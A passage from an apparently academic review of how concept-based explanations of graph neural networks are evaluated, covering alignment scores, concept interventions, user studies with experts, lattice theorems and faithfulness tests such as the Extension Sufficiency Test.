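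The overlap score for single neurons and F1 both avoid this problem. Armgaan and colleagues report F1 scores from 0.71 to 0.93 across eight datasets for the written rules in GnnXemplar.

The labels "has a square" and "red with a square" still have the same F1 score. No blue graph in the dataset has a square, so both labels apply to exactly the same graphs. To tell them apart, someone would have to attach a square to a blue graph and see which cluster the network puts it in.

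With k = 3, GCExplainer split the red graphs into those with squares and those without. The labels "red", "has a square" and "red with a square" all fit the cluster with squares. The clusters are good evidence that the network's vectors contain information about squares. But the network did not rely on squares alone, because it would then have misclassified the 100 red graphs without one, and it made no errors.

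In a third dataset, Kazhdan and colleagues again used the colours blue and red for the two classes, but gave 15% of the graphs in each class a square and 15% a single purple node. Neither feature helps predict the class. With k = 4, "square" and "purple node" each still matched a cluster with an alignment above 0.7, compared with 0.15 for a cluster filled at random. The researchers count this as a success because GCI can verify concepts that the task doesn't need. For a reviewer, it is also a warning that a label can fit a cluster well and be useless for explaining the prediction.

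Kazhdan and colleagues tried to detect such labels by training a simple classifier to predict each one from the network's last layer. The classifier's F1 was lower for squares and purple nodes than for the two colours. They attribute this to the network being less likely to keep information it doesn't need. That may well be true, but the two features are also much rarer than the colours, and rare labels tend to get lower F1 scores anyway.

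### Chemical groups and the blood–brain barrier

The molecular test used BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross from the blood into the brain. Kazhdan and colleagues wrote functions to check for six chemical groups: hydroxyl, ketone, phenyl, carboxyl, chlorine and fluorine. A seventh function checked for an aromatic ring, but none checked for the nitro group.

To test how well these labels predict the property, they ran all seven functions on every molecule and trained a classifier on the outputs. The classifier reached an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for their GNN and 0.5 for guessing.

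Kazhdan and colleagues describe 0.76 as close to the GNN's score. The labels improve on guessing by 0.26, about two thirds of the GNN's improvement of 0.38. This is respectable for seven yes-or-no questions, two of which are only about whether an element is present.

However, the calculation never uses the GNN. The labels would get the same 0.76 if the network had learned something else or had never been trained. The result shows only that a molecule's chemical groups carry information about whether it crosses the barrier.

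The alignment matrices depend on the network. Hydroxyl, ketone and the aromatic ring each aligned strongly with some concepts in both classes, so the presence of any one of them cannot by itself explain the difference between the classes. Chlorine looked more promising because it aligned with a concept only among the molecules that cross the barrier. Hydroxyl aligned with the same concept.

This finding may rest on a single molecule. In an appendix, Kazhdan and colleagues say that a concept dominated by chlorine and hydroxyl is a single outlier molecule, although they place it in the other class. If it is the same concept, its high alignment means very little, because every label scores either 0 or 1 on a cluster with one member. Papers that report an alignment matrix should also report the size of each cluster.

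### Recoding a node

Alignment compares a label with the clusters. An intervention tests whether the output depends on a concept by changing the concept's value and running the rest of the network again, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with GraphCast's cyclone feature.

In a concept graph network, the readout predicts a node's class from its concept values. Magister and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a misclassified node with the values [0.21, 0.93], which give it the binary code [0, 1].

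1. The reviewer has seen that most nodes with the code [0, 1] belong to grids, and has named the concept "grid nodes".
2. The reviewer looks at the misclassified node's neighbourhood and finds that it belongs to a circle.
3. The code for "circle nodes" is [1, 1], so the reviewer replaces the node's values with [1, 1].
4. The readout predicts the class again from the new values.

Both codes have a 1 in second place, but the edit also moves the second value from 0.93 to 1. The readout uses the exact values, so this small change could affect the prediction too. Changing only the first value would be a cleaner test.

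The readout does not use the names in its calculation. If the reviewer had named the two codes "ring" and "chain" and made the same replacement, the prediction would have changed in the same way. A changed prediction therefore shows that the output depends on the concept layer, but it does not show whether "grid" and "circle" are good names.

The names affect which correction the reviewer chooses in the third step. If people who couldn't see the class labels regularly fixed errors by choosing corrections based on the names, that would be evidence for the names, though other names might have led to the same corrections.

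Magister and colleagues report that correcting concepts raised test accuracy to over 98% on the synthetic datasets, including 100% on BA-Shapes and BA-Grid. Accuracy on BA-Community rose more gradually. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, accuracy rose by up to about ten percentage points with fewer than ten interventions.

In the last result, one intervention must affect many graphs. The network makes one prediction per molecule, so correcting nine single nodes could fix at most nine predictions, while a gain of ten percentage points would require fixing 40 even on a test set of only 400 molecules. Both networks have ten concept units, so an intervention may have meant correcting one unit throughout the test set. If so, "fewer than ten" interventions could mean correcting nearly all the units, and the gain would be much less impressive than it sounds.

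### Who made the corrections

Magister and colleagues present interventions as something human experts do, but they report no participants and don't say who or what supplied the corrections. A program probably supplied them. The original work on concept bottleneck models, which inspired these experiments, also measured its gains this way. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that the original experiments automatically replaced wrong concept values with the true ones.

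Those earlier models used concepts that people had labelled in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A concept graph network learns its own codes, so there is no list of correct ones. On BA-Shapes, a program could work out a suitable code from each node's position in its house, but Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary have no planted positions for a program to use.

The source of the corrections matters because it could reveal the true class. In node classification, if a program gave every misclassified node the values of a correctly classified node from the same true class, the readout would get every node right, whatever the codes represent. Even corrections based on position come close to this on BA-Shapes, since a node's position in the house determines its class. An accuracy of 100% would show that the readout responds to the codes consistently, but not that a person could have found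 the corrections.

Furby and colleagues had people make the corrections, though with images instead of graphs. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model to help them diagnose skin conditions, and 104 others used similar models to play blackjack. In the dermatology study, seven participants made 93 interventions, but only 14 of these changed the model's predicted diagnosis.

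Across the two studies, people's corrections often made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's predictions. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. They conclude that the models and the participants gave different weight to the same concepts. The same could happen with molecules, where a chemist might correctly mark a ring as present and make the network's prediction worse.

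Magister and colleagues also write that interventions can increase human trust, and the abstract of *Human Interventions in Concept Graph Networks* repeats this claim. Their 2022 experiments measured accuracy but not trust.

### Editing scores and weights on DHFR

Niu and colleagues tested interventions in their graph concept bottleneck model on the enzyme-inhibitor dataset DHFR. The model adds up weighted concept scores, so a person can edit the scores for one molecule or the weights for all molecules.

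In the basic version of the model, the researchers changed the concept scores of misclassified molecules and reran the final layer, which corrected 12 molecules and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. This couldn't create new errors because they left correctly classified molecules alone. A chemist with a new molecule doesn't yet know whether the prediction is wrong, so changing the scores could make a correct prediction wrong.

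The gain is also small compared with the number of errors. A gain of 1.6 percentage points from twelve corrections implies a total of about 750 molecules. The model had misclassified about 107 of them, and around 95 were still wrong afterwards.

In the version with a language model, Niu and colleagues edited the weights of two concepts they had identified as a purine ring and a pteridine ring.

1. Select molecules that belong to class 1 but that the model puts in class 0, provided that their predicted concept scores are similar enough to the correct ones.
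2. Calculate the average lead of class 0 over class 1 in these molecules, Δa, and their average score for the chosen concept, f.
3. Calculate the adjustment Δw = (Δa + b) / 2f, where b is a safety margin of 0.2.
4. Add Δw to the concept's weight for class 1 and subtract it from the weight for class 0.

For example, if class 0 leads by 0.4 on average and the average concept score is 0.7, then Δw = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43. A molecule with an average concept score moves 2 × 0.43 × 0.7 ≈ 0.6 towards class 1, which turns class 1's deficit of 0.4 into a lead of 0.2.

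The new weights also apply to every other molecule. If another molecule has the same concept score and the model correctly puts it in class 0 with a lead of 0.5, the edit makes that prediction wrong. The table shows both effects.

| Edit | Errors fixed | New errors | Net | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores, basic version | 12 | 0 | 12 | 85.7% → 87.3% |
| Weights for the purine ring | 11 | 6 | 5 | 86.1% → 86.8% |
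| Weights for the pteridine ring | 8 | 5 | 3 | 86.1% → 86.5% |
| Weights for both rings | 15 | 8 | 7 | 86.1% → 87.0% |

In the results Niu and colleagues report, editing both concepts together corrected 15 molecules, fewer than the 19 corrected by the two separate edits combined (11 and 8). The net correction was also smaller than the sum (7 against 8), as was the gain in accuracy (0.9 points against 1.1). These results contradict their claim that the joint edit corrected more molecules than the separate edits combined, which they take as evidence that the concepts work together.

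The joint edit did better than either edit alone, and it made eight new errors, compared with eleven from the separate edits. This could happen without any synergy, since the two edits may have fixed some of the same molecules. If the joint edit kept every correction that either edit made alone, the separate edits had four corrections in common.

The edit changed the purine ring's weight for class 0 from 0.384 to −0.037 and its weight for class 1 from −0.011 to 0.410, turning the ring from evidence for class 0 into about equally strong evidence for class 1. This changed whether the model was right for only 17 of about 750 molecules, and accuracy rose slightly. If the model relied heavily on purine rings to tell the classes apart, accuracy should have fallen a lot.

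One possible explanation is that other concepts carry much the same information. Another is that most molecules have similar scores for this concept, so the edit moves nearly all of them towards class 1 by a similar amount. The edit would then work like a lower threshold for class 1 and have little to do with purine rings. Niu and colleagues could check this by changing the constant term in the final layer and comparing the results.

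The procedure selected molecules by their true classes and a formula set the new weights; no chemist made any of the edits. Niu and colleagues then checked on the whole test set that each edit fixed more errors than it caused. Because they used the test molecules both to design and to approve the edits, 87.0% is not a fair estimate of how well the edited model would do on new molecules.

### Shuffling the labels

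Research on image models has better ways of reporting interventions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports both error correction, the share of wrong predictions that an intervention corrects, and collateral damage, the share of correct predictions that it makes wrong. By these measures, the joint edit on DHFR corrected about 14% of the errors and made about 1.2% of the correct predictions wrong. Because correct predictions were about six times as common as errors, the damage offset more than half of the corrections.

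*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also describes a control that tests whether the labels matter. It shuffles which concept label goes with which position in the concept layer, but keeps the number of concepts per image and the frequency of each concept the same. If interventions help just as much after the shuffle, the gain doesn't depend on the meaning of the labels.

Niu and colleagues could easily run a similar control on DHFR by applying their formula to randomly chosen subtrees and counting the corrections. They had already found that random concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as selected ones, so random edits might fix about as many errors as the original ones. If they did, the name "purine ring" would have contributed nothing to the correction.

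## Studies with participants and domain experts

The designers of a method usually judge its GNN concepts themselves, and they know which motif to expect. A stricter test would be to show drawings of the concepts to people who know nothing about the method and ask them questions with right and wrong answers. Ghorbani and colleagues ran a similar test for ACE, the image method that GCExplainer adapts to graphs.

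### Two tests from image research

In an odd-one-out test, about 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. Participants averaged 14.9 correct answers on the ACE questions and 14.6 on the others. Guessing would average 2.5 on each set.

In a naming test, 30 participants compared four segments of the same concept with four random segments from images of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept an average of 14.3 times out of 15, then described it in one word. On average, 56% of participants gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words.

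The naming test is more informative than the odd-one-out test, which could hardly distinguish a good concept from a mediocre one because nearly everyone passed it. When naming one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a network that detects faces would miss a person seen from behind. Chemists might disagree in the same way over whether a concept is "nitro group" or "nitro group on a carbon ring".

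None of the GNN papers discussed here reports either test, although both would be easy to copy. An odd-one-out test could also help researchers choose n, the number of hops each drawing extends from its node. Suppose five drawings show bottom nodes from the far side of a BA-Shapes house, and the sixth shows one from the near side. At n = 1, all six are rows of three nodes, so participants could only guess. At n = 2, if we ignore random edges, only the sixth drawing includes an edge to the base graph. If participants could spot it, that would be better evidence for n = 2 than a purity score, which tends to favour small drawings.

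The odd drawing should come from a similar cluster. If it came from the base graph, people could often pick it out by its size alone.

### Ratings of written explanations

The participant studies of GNN explanations asked people for their opinions. *GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) gave the language model GPT-4o the subgraph and feature importances from GNNExplainer, along with the network's prediction, and had it write a short narrative. The first of its two datasets linked 400 basketball players by their Twitter connections, and the network predicted whether a player earned more than the median. The second linked 1,000 films that shared actors, and the network predicted their ratings.

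Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners judged three formats: GNNExplainer's subgraph with feature scores, the narrative, and both together. For each format, they rated their agreement with eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the averages.

| Statement | Subgraph and scores | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
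| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| It gave me insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| It is clear and thorough | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| I feel confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| It is suitable for communicating predictions | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| I am likely to use it | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The combination did significantly better than the subgraph on all eight statements. The narrative alone did so on four: whether the explanation was understandable, clear and thorough, convincing, and suitable for communication. Its advantage on trust, insight, confidence and future use could be due to chance. Nineteen of the 20 participants called narratives a useful addition.

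Cedro and Martens argue that a story explains a prediction better than a plain list of the same facts, but the survey didn't include such a list. The higher ratings may show only that people like having the subgraph put into words. All the participants were specialists, although the method is also meant to help less technical users.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o added reasons that were not in GNNExplainer's output. For one player with a predicted high salary, GNNExplainer identified position and games played as important. The narrative added that small forwards are versatile and often earn more, and that appearing in many games signals competence. Nothing in GNNExplainer's output shows that the network represents versatility or competence. One heavily weighted connection led to a player with a low salary, which seems odd for a high-salary prediction, but the narrative presented it as a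 sign of a strong social relation.

Additions like these can make an explanation more convincing whether or not they accurately describe the network. The trust ratings are similarly hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only when the prediction deserves it, and participants did not have to tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Text or drawings

Armgaan and colleagues ran a larger survey for GnnXemplar, which describes groups of nodes with written rules. Sixty people answered five questions each, saying which of two explanations of the same class they preferred. One explanation was text and the other was a drawing of one or more subgraphs.

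| Dataset | Chose text | Chose drawing |
|---|---|---|
| TAGCora, a citation network | 43 | 17 |
| Questions, users of a question-and-answer site | 41 | 19 |
| Questions, with a small and simple drawing | 36 | 24 |
| BA-Shapes | 42 | 18 |
| BA-Shapes | 38 | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

An appendix mentions 275 comparisons, but the rows add up to 300. Five answers from the same person aren't independent, so counting people is more useful. A clear majority still favored text, with 45 people choosing it more often and 15 choosing drawings more often.

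GnnXemplar's rules normally mention node features, such as keywords in a paper, which a drawing can't easily show. Armgaan and colleagues made the comparison fairer by removing these features from the text, so that both formats described only structure. They also included the simple drawing to check that people weren't choosing text automatically. As they had hoped, the preference for text was not statistically significant with that drawing, though 60% still chose text.

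All participants had a background in computer science or engineering and knew at least some machine learning. The welcome page stated that there were no right or wrong answers. One criterion was whether an explanation would hold for every node in the class, but participants had no way to check this, so they could have chosen a wrong rule written in clear English.

Participants who judged rules by how sensible they sounded might well have rejected a correct one, too. For example, the rule that exposed the network's mistake about inactive users at first seemed contradictory even to Armgaan and colleagues.

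### Predicting what the network will do

Preferences are useful for deciding how to present an explanation. To measure understanding, researchers could show people an explanation, give them new graphs, and ask what the network will predict. A second group would answer the same questions without the explanation. None of the GNN papers discussed here reports such a test. Furby and colleagues measured how well people performed with concept models, but their models classified images.

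The choice of graphs would matter a lot. GCExplainer's network for Mutagenicity was right about 87% of test molecules, so a chemist who knew every true label could ignore the explanation and still predict the network's output 87% of the time. If the network were wrong about half the molecules shown to participants, the same chemist would score only 50%. Someone who had learned from the explanation that the network relies on a misleading side chain could do better.

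ACE also suggests a good kind of question, which is to have participants predict the network's output on a new input built with the concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they tried, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to that class. Pieces of basketball jersey seemed to be enough for "basketball". People who had seen the concepts might predict this, while people who hadn't would probably expect the network to fail. For graphs, researchers would attach a nitro group or a side chain to an unfamiliar molecule and ask participants to predict its class.

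### Pathologists and breast cancer

Experts can contribute without looking at explanations. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020), Jaume, Pati and colleagues trained a GNN to classify images of breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Each node was a cell nucleus, with edges to nearby nuclei. Three pathologists ranked five properties of nuclei (size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromaticity) by how much each helps to distinguish two of the classes. The researchers measured chromaticity from the texture of the stain.

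They then used the rankings to score local explainers.

1. In each image, take the nuclei that the explainer marks as most important, trying several numbers from 5 to 50.
2. Measure one property of these nuclei, such as size, and calculate how far its distribution differs between two classes.
3. Repeat this for all five properties.
4. Correlate the five differences with the pathologists' ranking.

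If an explainer picks large nuclei in malignant tissue and small ones in benign tissue, the difference in size will be large. That improves the score if the pathologists also ranked size highly. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. GraphGrad-CAM and GraphGrad-CAM++ use gradients to find important nuclei, while GraphLRP traces the output score back through the layers.

| Explainer | Benign or atypical | Benign or malignant | Atypical or malignant |
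|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GraphLRP | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Random nuclei | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.18 |

GraphGrad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists overall. But each correlation uses only five data points, so even 0.59 could easily arise by chance. No explainer agreed with the pathologists about benign and atypical tissue. The network was least accurate on that pair, at 77%, so it may not have learned what pathologists look for. The explainers may also have picked the wrong nuclei, and the score can't distinguish between these two causes.

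The pathologists gave their rankings independently of the explanations, so an attractive picture couldn't sway them, and researchers can reuse the rankings for any number of explainers. However, explainers score higher when they agree with the pathologists. If the network relied on a staining artefact, an explainer that correctly revealed this would probably score badly.

Jaume and colleagues write in their abstract that expert pathologists validated the findings. In the experiments, the pathologists helped score the explainers by ranking the properties, but Jaume and colleagues don't describe asking them whether any explanation was good.

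Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues report no clinicians taking part in the work for their paper, which is subtitled "Concepts and Explanations for Clinicians". They applied GCExplainer to breast-cancer slides with k = 128. For one image of invasive cancer, the logic-explained network based its explanation on concepts 8 and 79. The researchers themselves named the concepts after comparing cells from the image with typical examples from the training data. They thought that the central cells of concept 8 were probably dividing and that those of concept 79 had unusually complex nuclei.

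The first of these names would be quite easy to check. Researchers could show a pathologist cells from concept 8 mixed with cells from other concepts, without labelling them, and ask which are dividing. Even if the answers matched, "dividing cell" might be incomplete, because both names describe only the central cell, while the examples were three-hop neighbourhoods and the embeddings also contain information about surrounding cells.

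Checking every concept would take much longer. The logic-explained network had pruned 17 other concepts found in the image, some of them more widespread than the two in the explanation. Completeness was highest, at about 82%, with k = 256 concepts. At five examples per concept, a pathologist would have to look at 1,280 examples. With only four concepts, completeness was still between 71% and 74%, depending on the strength of the penalty that keeps explanations short. A clinic might reasonably accept the lower score for concepts that someone has time to inspect.

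Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues propose as the next step a "Doctor-in-the-loop", in which experts would write the interpretations and check both the concepts and their importance.

### A human evaluation without participants

Niu and colleagues identified purine and pteridine rings in DHFR, a dataset of enzyme inhibitors, and call this a human evaluation, but they report no participants. They cite four biochemical papers as confirmation that both rings are key active groups in inhibitors of the DHFR enzyme.

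This is a literature check by the model's designers. It has some value, because a ring with no known connection to the enzyme would have been a reason for doubt. But the model has 256 concepts, 64 at each of four layers, and there is a large literature to search, so finding two matches isn't very surprising. The comparison would be more convincing if chemists had listed the expected groups beforehand, as they had for the mutagens in GraphTrail's evaluation.

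The literature could also supply a prediction to test. If both rings help a molecule inhibit the enzyme, both should count as evidence for the inhibiting class. Niu and colleagues don't say which class that is. In the model's weights, the purine ring clearly favours class 0, while the pteridine ring favours it only slightly (0.188 against 0.094). Accuracy rose a little after the edits that made both rings favour class 1, which is hard to explain if the model uses the rings as a biochemist would.

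A proper human evaluation would be fairly simple. Chemists would see selected and random subtrees mapped onto molecules, without knowing which were which, and mark the ones they expect to affect the enzyme. Random concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as selected ones, so it would be interesting to know whether chemists found nearly as many meaningful groups among the random ones.

Expert knowledge matters most for rare patterns, such as those in Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary that Magister and colleagues lacked the expertise to confirm. Functions that test for chemical groups, as in GCI, would help only if someone had already thought of the right group to test for. A toxicologist might recognise a rare motif at once or confirm that it means nothing.

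### Lattices and proofs

In mathematics, unlike in pathology and chemistry, a proof can settle whether a pattern matters. *Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures* (Giannini, Fioravanti et al., 2023) applies concept-based GNNs to lattices. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound, x ∨ y, and a greatest lower bound, x ∧ y. Drawing an edge from each element to the ones directly above it turns the lattice into a graph.

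A lattice is distributive if every choice of x, y and z satisfies

x ∨ (y ∧ z) = (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z)

It is modular, a weaker property, if the following holds whenever x ≤ y:

x ∨ (y ∧ z) = y ∧ (x ∨ z)

Two small lattices, M₃ and N₅, determine whether a lattice is modular or distributive. M₃ has a bottom, a top, and three unrelated elements a, b and c between them. Since b ∧ c is the bottom, a ∨ (b ∧ c) = a. But a ∨ b and a ∨ c are both the top, so (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) is also the top, and M₃ is not distributive. N₅ has two separate paths from bottom to top, one through a and then c, the other through b. In N₅, a ∨ (c ∧ b) = a but c ∧ (a ∨ b) = c, so it is not even modular. Dedekind proved that a lattice is modular exactly when it doesn't contain N₅. Birkhoff proved that it is distributive exactly when it contains neither N₅ nor M₃.

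Giannini and colleagues generated more than 29,000 lattices and labelled them by checking the equations directly, which takes only 8³ = 512 checks for an equation in three variables on an eight-element lattice. Their networks assign each node to one concept and classify the lattice with a linear layer. The researchers drew the five concepts that counted most strongly against each property, and the results matched the theorems' predictions. N₅ appeared among the concepts for non-modular lattices but never in modular ones, while M₃ appeared in both. In the distributivity task, N₅ and M₃ appeared only in non-distributive lattices.

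The theorems already had proofs, so although Giannini and colleagues call this an empirical validation of them, it is better evidence for the method, which pointed to the structures that mathematicians knew to be decisive. Proved theorems are also a much firmer standard of comparison than a chemist's expectation or a survey. It helps that Stefano Fioravanti, one of the lead authors, had already published in universal algebra.

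The team also found patterns for two related properties, join and meet semidistributivity, and these patterns fit earlier work by Jónsson and Rival. The team suggests that such patterns could lead to new conjectures, though they prove no new theorem in the main text. Anyone with a candidate pattern could search small lattices for a counterexample before attempting a proof, while chemists have no equally easy way to test a new chemical group.

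A proof about lattices doesn't show what the network detects. As a graph, N₅ is a five-node ring. In the paper's worked example, all nodes start with the same feature and messages pass along edges in both directions. If the trained networks worked this way, a node in a standalone N₅ would have the same embedding as a node in the square four-element lattice, which is distributive. The network could still separate the two lattices by counting nodes, but "N₅" would be the wrong name for the concept.

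The drawings can also fail to show copies of N₅, because a copy may skip elements. For example, a six-node ring with a bottom, a top and two elements on each side isn't modular, because leaving out one of the side elements gives N₅. But its graph contains no five-node ring for a reviewer to find.

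## What a reviewer's approval does not show

Suppose a chemist looks at five drawings from a Mutagenicity cluster, recognises a nitro group in each, and approves the name "nitro group". This approval does not show that the network uses nitro groups to predict mutations. That conclusion also requires that the five drawings are typical of the cluster, that the network responds to the nitro group and not to something that usually accompanies it, and that the prediction depends on the cluster. A claim about more than this one network also requires the concept to appear again after retraining.

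An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person expects, and faithful if it agrees with what the network computes. A reviewer's approval directly measures only plausibility. Magister and Liò make the same distinction for attention scores. They cite a study of whether attention increases people's trust, and point out that the study didn't test whether attention reflects the network's computation, which they call "a much stronger requirement for explanation".

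### Solving the task without the motif

Researchers often test an explanation method by planting a motif in the graphs and checking whether the explanation highlights it. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object that the network may have reached the right label without using the motif. A faithful explanation would then score poorly, while one that highlighted the motif would score well despite misrepresenting what the network did. A reviewer who expects the motif makes the same comparison by eye, and so can approve a wrong explanation for the same reason.

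One problem is that a network can use one class as its default answer. In the dataset BA-2Motifs, each graph has either a house or a five-node ring attached. A network can detect only the house and output "ring" whenever the house is absent. It would classify every graph correctly without representing a ring.

Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, again including Faber and Wattenhofer, found a default of this kind on BA-2Motifs in *DT+GNN* (2022). Their network has rules a person can read, because each node is always in one of a few discrete states and each layer updates that state by counting the node's neighbours in each state. After training, the researchers replace the small neural networks inside the layers with decision trees and prune the trees.

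Some of the resulting rules have little to do with the expected motifs. On Tree-Cycles, the network recognised ring nodes by whether they had neighbours with exactly two connections. Every node in a ring has at least one such neighbour and most tree nodes have none, so the rule works without detecting a closed ring. On MUTAG, counting the atoms' bonds was enough for 89% accuracy. On PROTEINS, the last layer counts the nodes that represent certain chemical structures and ignores how they are connected.

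BA-Shapes also lets a network take a shortcut, separating the houses from the base graph after one layer by counting neighbours. Nearly all base nodes have at least five neighbours, because each new one is added with five edges, while a house node has at most four unless a random edge adds another. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the triangle or the square alone is enough even to tell the parts of a house apart correctly.

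These cases show only what a network can do, and GCExplainer's networks, which have a different design, may have learned other rules. One can also fairly argue that an accurate network must have learned something that nearly always coincides with the motif in its data, so the motif's name describes it well enough on that data. The name becomes a problem when the motif and what the network learned no longer occur together, as would happen with the chemist's misleading side chain.

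*GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a way to test whether a network recognizes a motif or only a feature of it. A network had reached 99.64% accuracy on a dataset of several motifs, including House-X, a house with both diagonals drawn across its square. The researchers inferred from their explanation which feature the network relied on, then drew eight other shapes with that feature. The network gave all eight a high probability of being House-X. A reviewer who looked only at examples from the dataset would have had no reason to doubt that the network recognized House-X itself.

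### Networks that highlight their own evidence

One response is to build a network that makes its predictions using only the explanation it shows. Self-explainable GNNs try to do this with an extractor, which reads the whole graph and selects a small subgraph, and a classifier, which predicts the label from that subgraph alone.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that having an extractor highlight part of a graph for a classifier to use doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. In its example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the label perfectly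 from the highlighted colour, but the explanation contains none of the red or blue nodes that determine the label.

The proof covers five published designs and shows that such an explanation is compatible with the best possible performance, but not that training will lead to it. Azzolin and colleagues therefore first deliberately trained three designs, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, to give false explanations. On Mutagenicity, GSAT learned to highlight hydrogen atoms in molecules it labelled mutagenic and carbon atoms in the others. Its accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 80.6% after normal training. A chemist would probably reject this explanation, since both elements are common in both classes.

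Another of their experiments produced false explanations that a reviewer would approve. They turned images of handwritten digits into graphs and coloured two corner patches according to the digit. They then trained the networks to highlight only the digit, as a person would expect. SMGNN had 100% accuracy on validation data, and its highlighting matched the digit almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.3%. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when the researchers gave the patches the colours of a different digit, and to 9.6% when they blacked out the digit but kept the coloured patches, so the network needed both. A reviewer could not have learned from the explanation that the network used the colours.

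To detect such cases, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the highlighted subgraph R, adds random pieces of the rest of the graph G, and runs the whole network f on each result G′:

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d measures how much the output changes. If R contains everything that matters, removing other parts of the graph shouldn't change the prediction. The researchers tried 50 partial versions of each graph and rejected the explanation if any of them changed the prediction or made it very uncertain. This can reject a good explanation, because some partial graphs look unlike anything in the training data. But in a check with explanations that contained everything relevant, EST rejected at most 7%.

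They then trained the networks normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. The table shows some of the results. The sentences are about films, and each word is a node.

| Network | Data | Accuracy | Explanations EST rejected | What the network highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | Red and blue nodes | 98.9% | 86.8% | The green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN | Digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
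| SMGNN | Mutagenicity | 77.9% | 75.2% | Single atoms, not chemical groups |
| GSAT | Mutagenicity | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms, not chemical groups |
| GSAT | Digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| SMGNN | Sentences | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| GSAT | Sentences | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

So false explanations sometimes arise without anyone intending them. The last row also shows a weakness in the test, since an explanation that highlights everything is sure to pass.

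Other faithfulness scores can miss these failures. One common score deletes random edges outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction changes. It rejected none of SMGNN's deliberately false explanations for the red and blue nodes, where the label depends on colours rather than edges. EST rejected 48% of them.

Even the ranking of networks by faithfulness depends on the choice of score. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations from several networks by changing the parts of the graphs that the explanations left out. GSAT came second to a network called LECI when the test allowed those parts to be swapped with parts of other graphs (78 against 81, higher is better). When the test only deleted edges, GSAT came first (84 against 82). A claim that a concept is faithful therefore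 means little without a description of the changes tested.

The same paper proves that perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative for ordinary GNNs whose layers always give different outputs for different inputs. In such a network with L layers, anything within L hops of a node can affect the node's output, so a perfectly faithful explanation has to include that whole neighbourhood, as a GCExplainer drawing does when n equals L. In practice, the aim has to be a simpler explanation that is faithful enough for some purpose.

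Concept graph networks could have a similar problem, though neither paper tests them. Message passing combines information from a node's whole neighbourhood before the concept module gives the node its code, so a code that looks like "carbon ring" could also carry information about a nearby nitro group. Azzolin and colleagues mention that researchers have found similar failures in concept bottleneck models. These failures might help explain why Niu and colleagues found that random concepts did nearly as well as selected ones.

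*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), from the same group, offers a partial remedy by adding a second channel for simple rules about node features. This channel can directly express a rule such as "more blue than red", which is awkward to show as a subgraph. Faithfulness rose almost tenfold in some settings but showed no clear gain on another dataset.

### Five good examples

Magister and colleagues show the five members of a cluster nearest its centre, and these can all come from houses even if many of the other members do not. Suppose a cluster has 100 members, 60 in houses and 40 in grids, and that all the house nodes share one embedding and all the grid nodes share another, at a distance of 1. The centre is the average of all 100 embeddings, so it lies 0.4 from the house nodes and 0.6 from the grid nodes, and all five examples come from houses.

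The same would happen with 51 house nodes and 49 grid nodes, because the average always lies closer to the larger group. Purity would still be zero, the best possible score, because it compares only the three nearest drawings.

Showing random members would usually reveal the problem, because five random members of this cluster would all be houses only about 7% of the time. Smaller minorities are harder to spot. If one member in ten were different, a reviewer would need to see 29 random examples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

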